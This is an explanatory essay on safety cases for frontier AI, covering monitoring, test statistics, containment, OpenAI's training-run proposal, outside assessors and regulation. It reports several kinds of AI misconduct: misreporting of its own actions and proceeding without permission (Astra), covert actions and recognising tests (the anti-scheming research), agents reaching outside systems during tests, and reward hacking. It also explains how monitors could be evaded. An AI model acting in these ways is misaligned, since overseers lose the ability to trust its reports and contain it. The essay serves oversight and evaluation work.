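In *Safety cases at AISI*, AISI considered capability tests sufficient for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. This argument no longer works for hacking by the strongest models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs in the company's own tests, and in August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. Developers of such models have to argue that the model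 will not misuse its abilities, or that safeguards will stop it if it tries. AISI's list of *Safety Cases* includes 2025 examples for safeguards against misuse and for AI control, which covers safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to defeat them.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because behaviour tests showed it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

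Developers also monitor running models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system in which classifiers, programs trained to recognise warning signs, check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

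An agent, a model that acts through software tools, could do a lot of damage in that time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. But somebody still has to notice the problem and give the command.

### A small worked example

The AI Security Institute says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to answer calls about appointments. The agent can look up patients' records, and the main danger is that it gives a record to the wrong person. A separate access-control program checks each lookup against the caller's identity. The core of the safety case might be:

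| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will give a record to the wrong person on fewer than one call in 100,000 |
| Argument | A leak requires the agent to request the wrong record and the access-control program to allow it. The agent does this on fewer than one call in 1,000, and the program allows fewer than one such request in 100 |
| Evidence | In 3,000 simulated calls, the agent never requested a wrong record. Testers sent the program 300 wrong requests, and it refused them all |
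| Doubt | Real callers may behave differently, the agent's wrong requests may differ from the testers', and a mistake in the hospital's identity data could defeat both protections |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. In this example, the scope might be one hospital, one version of the model and calls in English. If the supplier updates the model, the 3,000 calls are evidence about a version that the hospital no longer uses.

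The row of doubts shows where to improve the system. If the hospital receives 200,000 calls a year, the claim still allows about two leaks. A proof of the access-control program, like Amazon's for its authorization engine, would cover every request instead of 300. It would not correct errors in the identity data, which the hospital would have to check separately.

Real safety cases are much harder to write. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for problems that traditional safety cases handle badly, including models that change and tests that have no known right answer. Anthropic expects a full safety case for an advanced model to run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally like the case to support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

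### What 3,000 clean trials can support

The hospital's limit of one call in 1,000 comes from the zero-failure formula for flight hours, applied to separate trials. If the agent fails on a fraction p of calls, its chance of completing n calls without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Similarly, 300 trials without a failure support a limit of about one in 100. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

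A limit of one in 1,000 is weak for a system that many people use. At 200,000 calls a year, it allows 200 wrong requests, all of which the access-control program would have to catch. Lowering the limit to one wrong request a year by testing the agent alone would take about 600,000 trials without a wrong request.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times, they have 3,000 results. But if the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, those results are equivalent to about 30 independent trials, which support a failure-rate limit of only about one in ten.

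All these limits hold only if real use resembles the trials. A hospital can make its simulated calls more realistic by basing them on recordings of real ones, but it cannot do this for callers who set out to trick the agent.

### Models that recognise tests

Even realistic tests can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests.

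However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

In the hospital example, suppose the agent recognises 90% of the simulated calls as simulated and always behaves well on those. Only the other 300 calls provide evidence about its behaviour when it classifies a caller as real, so the upper limit on how often it misbehaves with such callers rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognises every simulated call, the trials support no limit at all, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Flight-control software doesn't have this problem, because it does the same thing with the same inputs whether the aircraft is real or simulated.

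OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which a training run may not continue, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is useful, but recognition is easiest to measure when a model writes down its suspicion, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

For the same reason, OpenAI advises developers to keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the automatic graders that score its work in training. If graders penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable, so this evidence may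 be weakest for the models that most need monitoring.

### Test environments as ordinary software

In 2026, AI agents from several companies reached external systems during tests, partly because the test environments were misconfigured. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that disclosed such incidents.

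A test environment is ordinary software and, unlike the model inside it, can have a short specification, such as a rule that programs inside may communicate only with listed services. Engineers can test that rule, have attackers try to break it, or prove that parts of the environment enforce it. The helicopter test of the seL4 kernel and Amazon's work on Firecracker, the program that separates cloud customers, addressed much the same problem.

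Even with a proof of the kernel, security would still depend on the configuration, since a perfect kernel will enforce a mistaken list of permissions. Automatically comparing the real settings with the intended ones before every test may prevent more trouble than the proof.

A capable agent under test is in the same position as an attacker, because it chooses what to try. A long period without an escape is weak evidence that the next model will be contained, because that model may be better at finding a way out.

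OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company should now train frontier models without live internet access. The company puts several layers of isolation between these models and its other systems, and has its strongest models try to get past them. Such attacks test the configuration as well as the code.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In 2026, some of the problems with frontier models arose during training and testing, before customers could use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational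 north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the approval process:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
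3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case. The company would also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did and publish the results of investigations into serious incidents.

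The automatic pause is a good safeguard because nobody has to decide to stop a valuable run. The vetoes are weaker, since everyone who holds one works for the company and may want the model finished. The blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. In thezvi's view, the plan would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because it relies on listing the ways things could go wrong.

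Thezvi also suggests counting an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Google similarly gave a public identifier to the memory error in Android's Rust code, although the error never reached a release. Blocked attempts are more common than successful ones, so developers can learn from them sooner.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company later uses or releases the model. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Around the start of December, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability.

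InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels.

### What outside assessors can see

A company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case has an obvious conflict of interest. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe their tasks:

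| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its own tests missed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's behaviour tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

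Apollo's assessment has the structure of a small safety case. Six people will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is especially valuable because it concerns real work, which a model is less likely to mistake for a test. But it depends on the fourth, because the record of internal use would also look clean if the monitors had missed an attempt.

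Transluce's review is closer to testing the reference model than to testing the program. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend). If the tests miss such behaviour, even thousands of clean results are little evidence that it is absent.

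The assessors will work under restrictions. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the omission affects those conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees some assessors talk to, and that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

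Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic will give METR's staff employee-like access to its tools and systems, but not to sensitive information such as the design of its models.

Outside investigators need time as well as access. Those who investigated OpenAI's July incident had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident. OpenAI's new assessments are longer, but each covers only a small part of the claims a full safety case would include.

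### What laws and agreements require

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) list its four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use.
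2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor to assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board to review the audits and make the company fix problems.

The accord originally had no timetable for this. On 3 December the White House announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

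The layers resemble those of a mature safety regime, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement. It also lacks anything like the objectives in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, which specify the evidence an auditor should expect at each level of danger. Two auditors could therefore apply very different standards and both comply with the accord.

Illinois will legally require audits of AI developers from 2028. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks under California law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to released models, and to internal ones in some cases where a model might get round human oversight. Courts may also add pressure after something goes wrong. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

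### Deciding first and arguing afterwards

Critics of safety cases worry that a company will decide to go ahead and then write an argument to justify it. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, has warned that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would ask them to look for ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years.

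AI companies face strong pressure to decide quickly. According to DT Next, which carried a New York Times investigation, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the July incident that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

People can also use statistics to justify a decision they have already made. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, and runs 3,000 trials on each. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing every trial, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the safety case reports only that version's results, they look like good evidence of a lower failure rate, although all 20 versions are equally unsafe.

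*Safety cases for frontier AI* gives the main reply, which is that requiring a company to write out its argument makes the mistakes easier for staff and outsiders to find. Without a safety case, the company would usually make a similar decision and leave its assumptions unstated. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and call them "risk cases", so that attention stayed on what could go wrong. OpenAI's written dissents serve the same purpose if the people who write them can criticise a run without harming their careers.

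David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks the industry needs to look beyond rules to its culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that people determined to get round a rule will find a way. Some workarounds are easier to prevent than others. For example, a company can state before testing which results would stop a run or a release, and report every version it tested.

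The best evidence that a safety case is more than a justification is that it changed a decision to the company's disadvantage. GPT-6.1 Astra is only a partial example, because Altman said the model would not have been good for users, which is also a commercial reason to withhold it. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September to training and testing its most capable models is a stronger example, since the company says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the halt followed an incident, whereas a safety case should stop a run before one happens.
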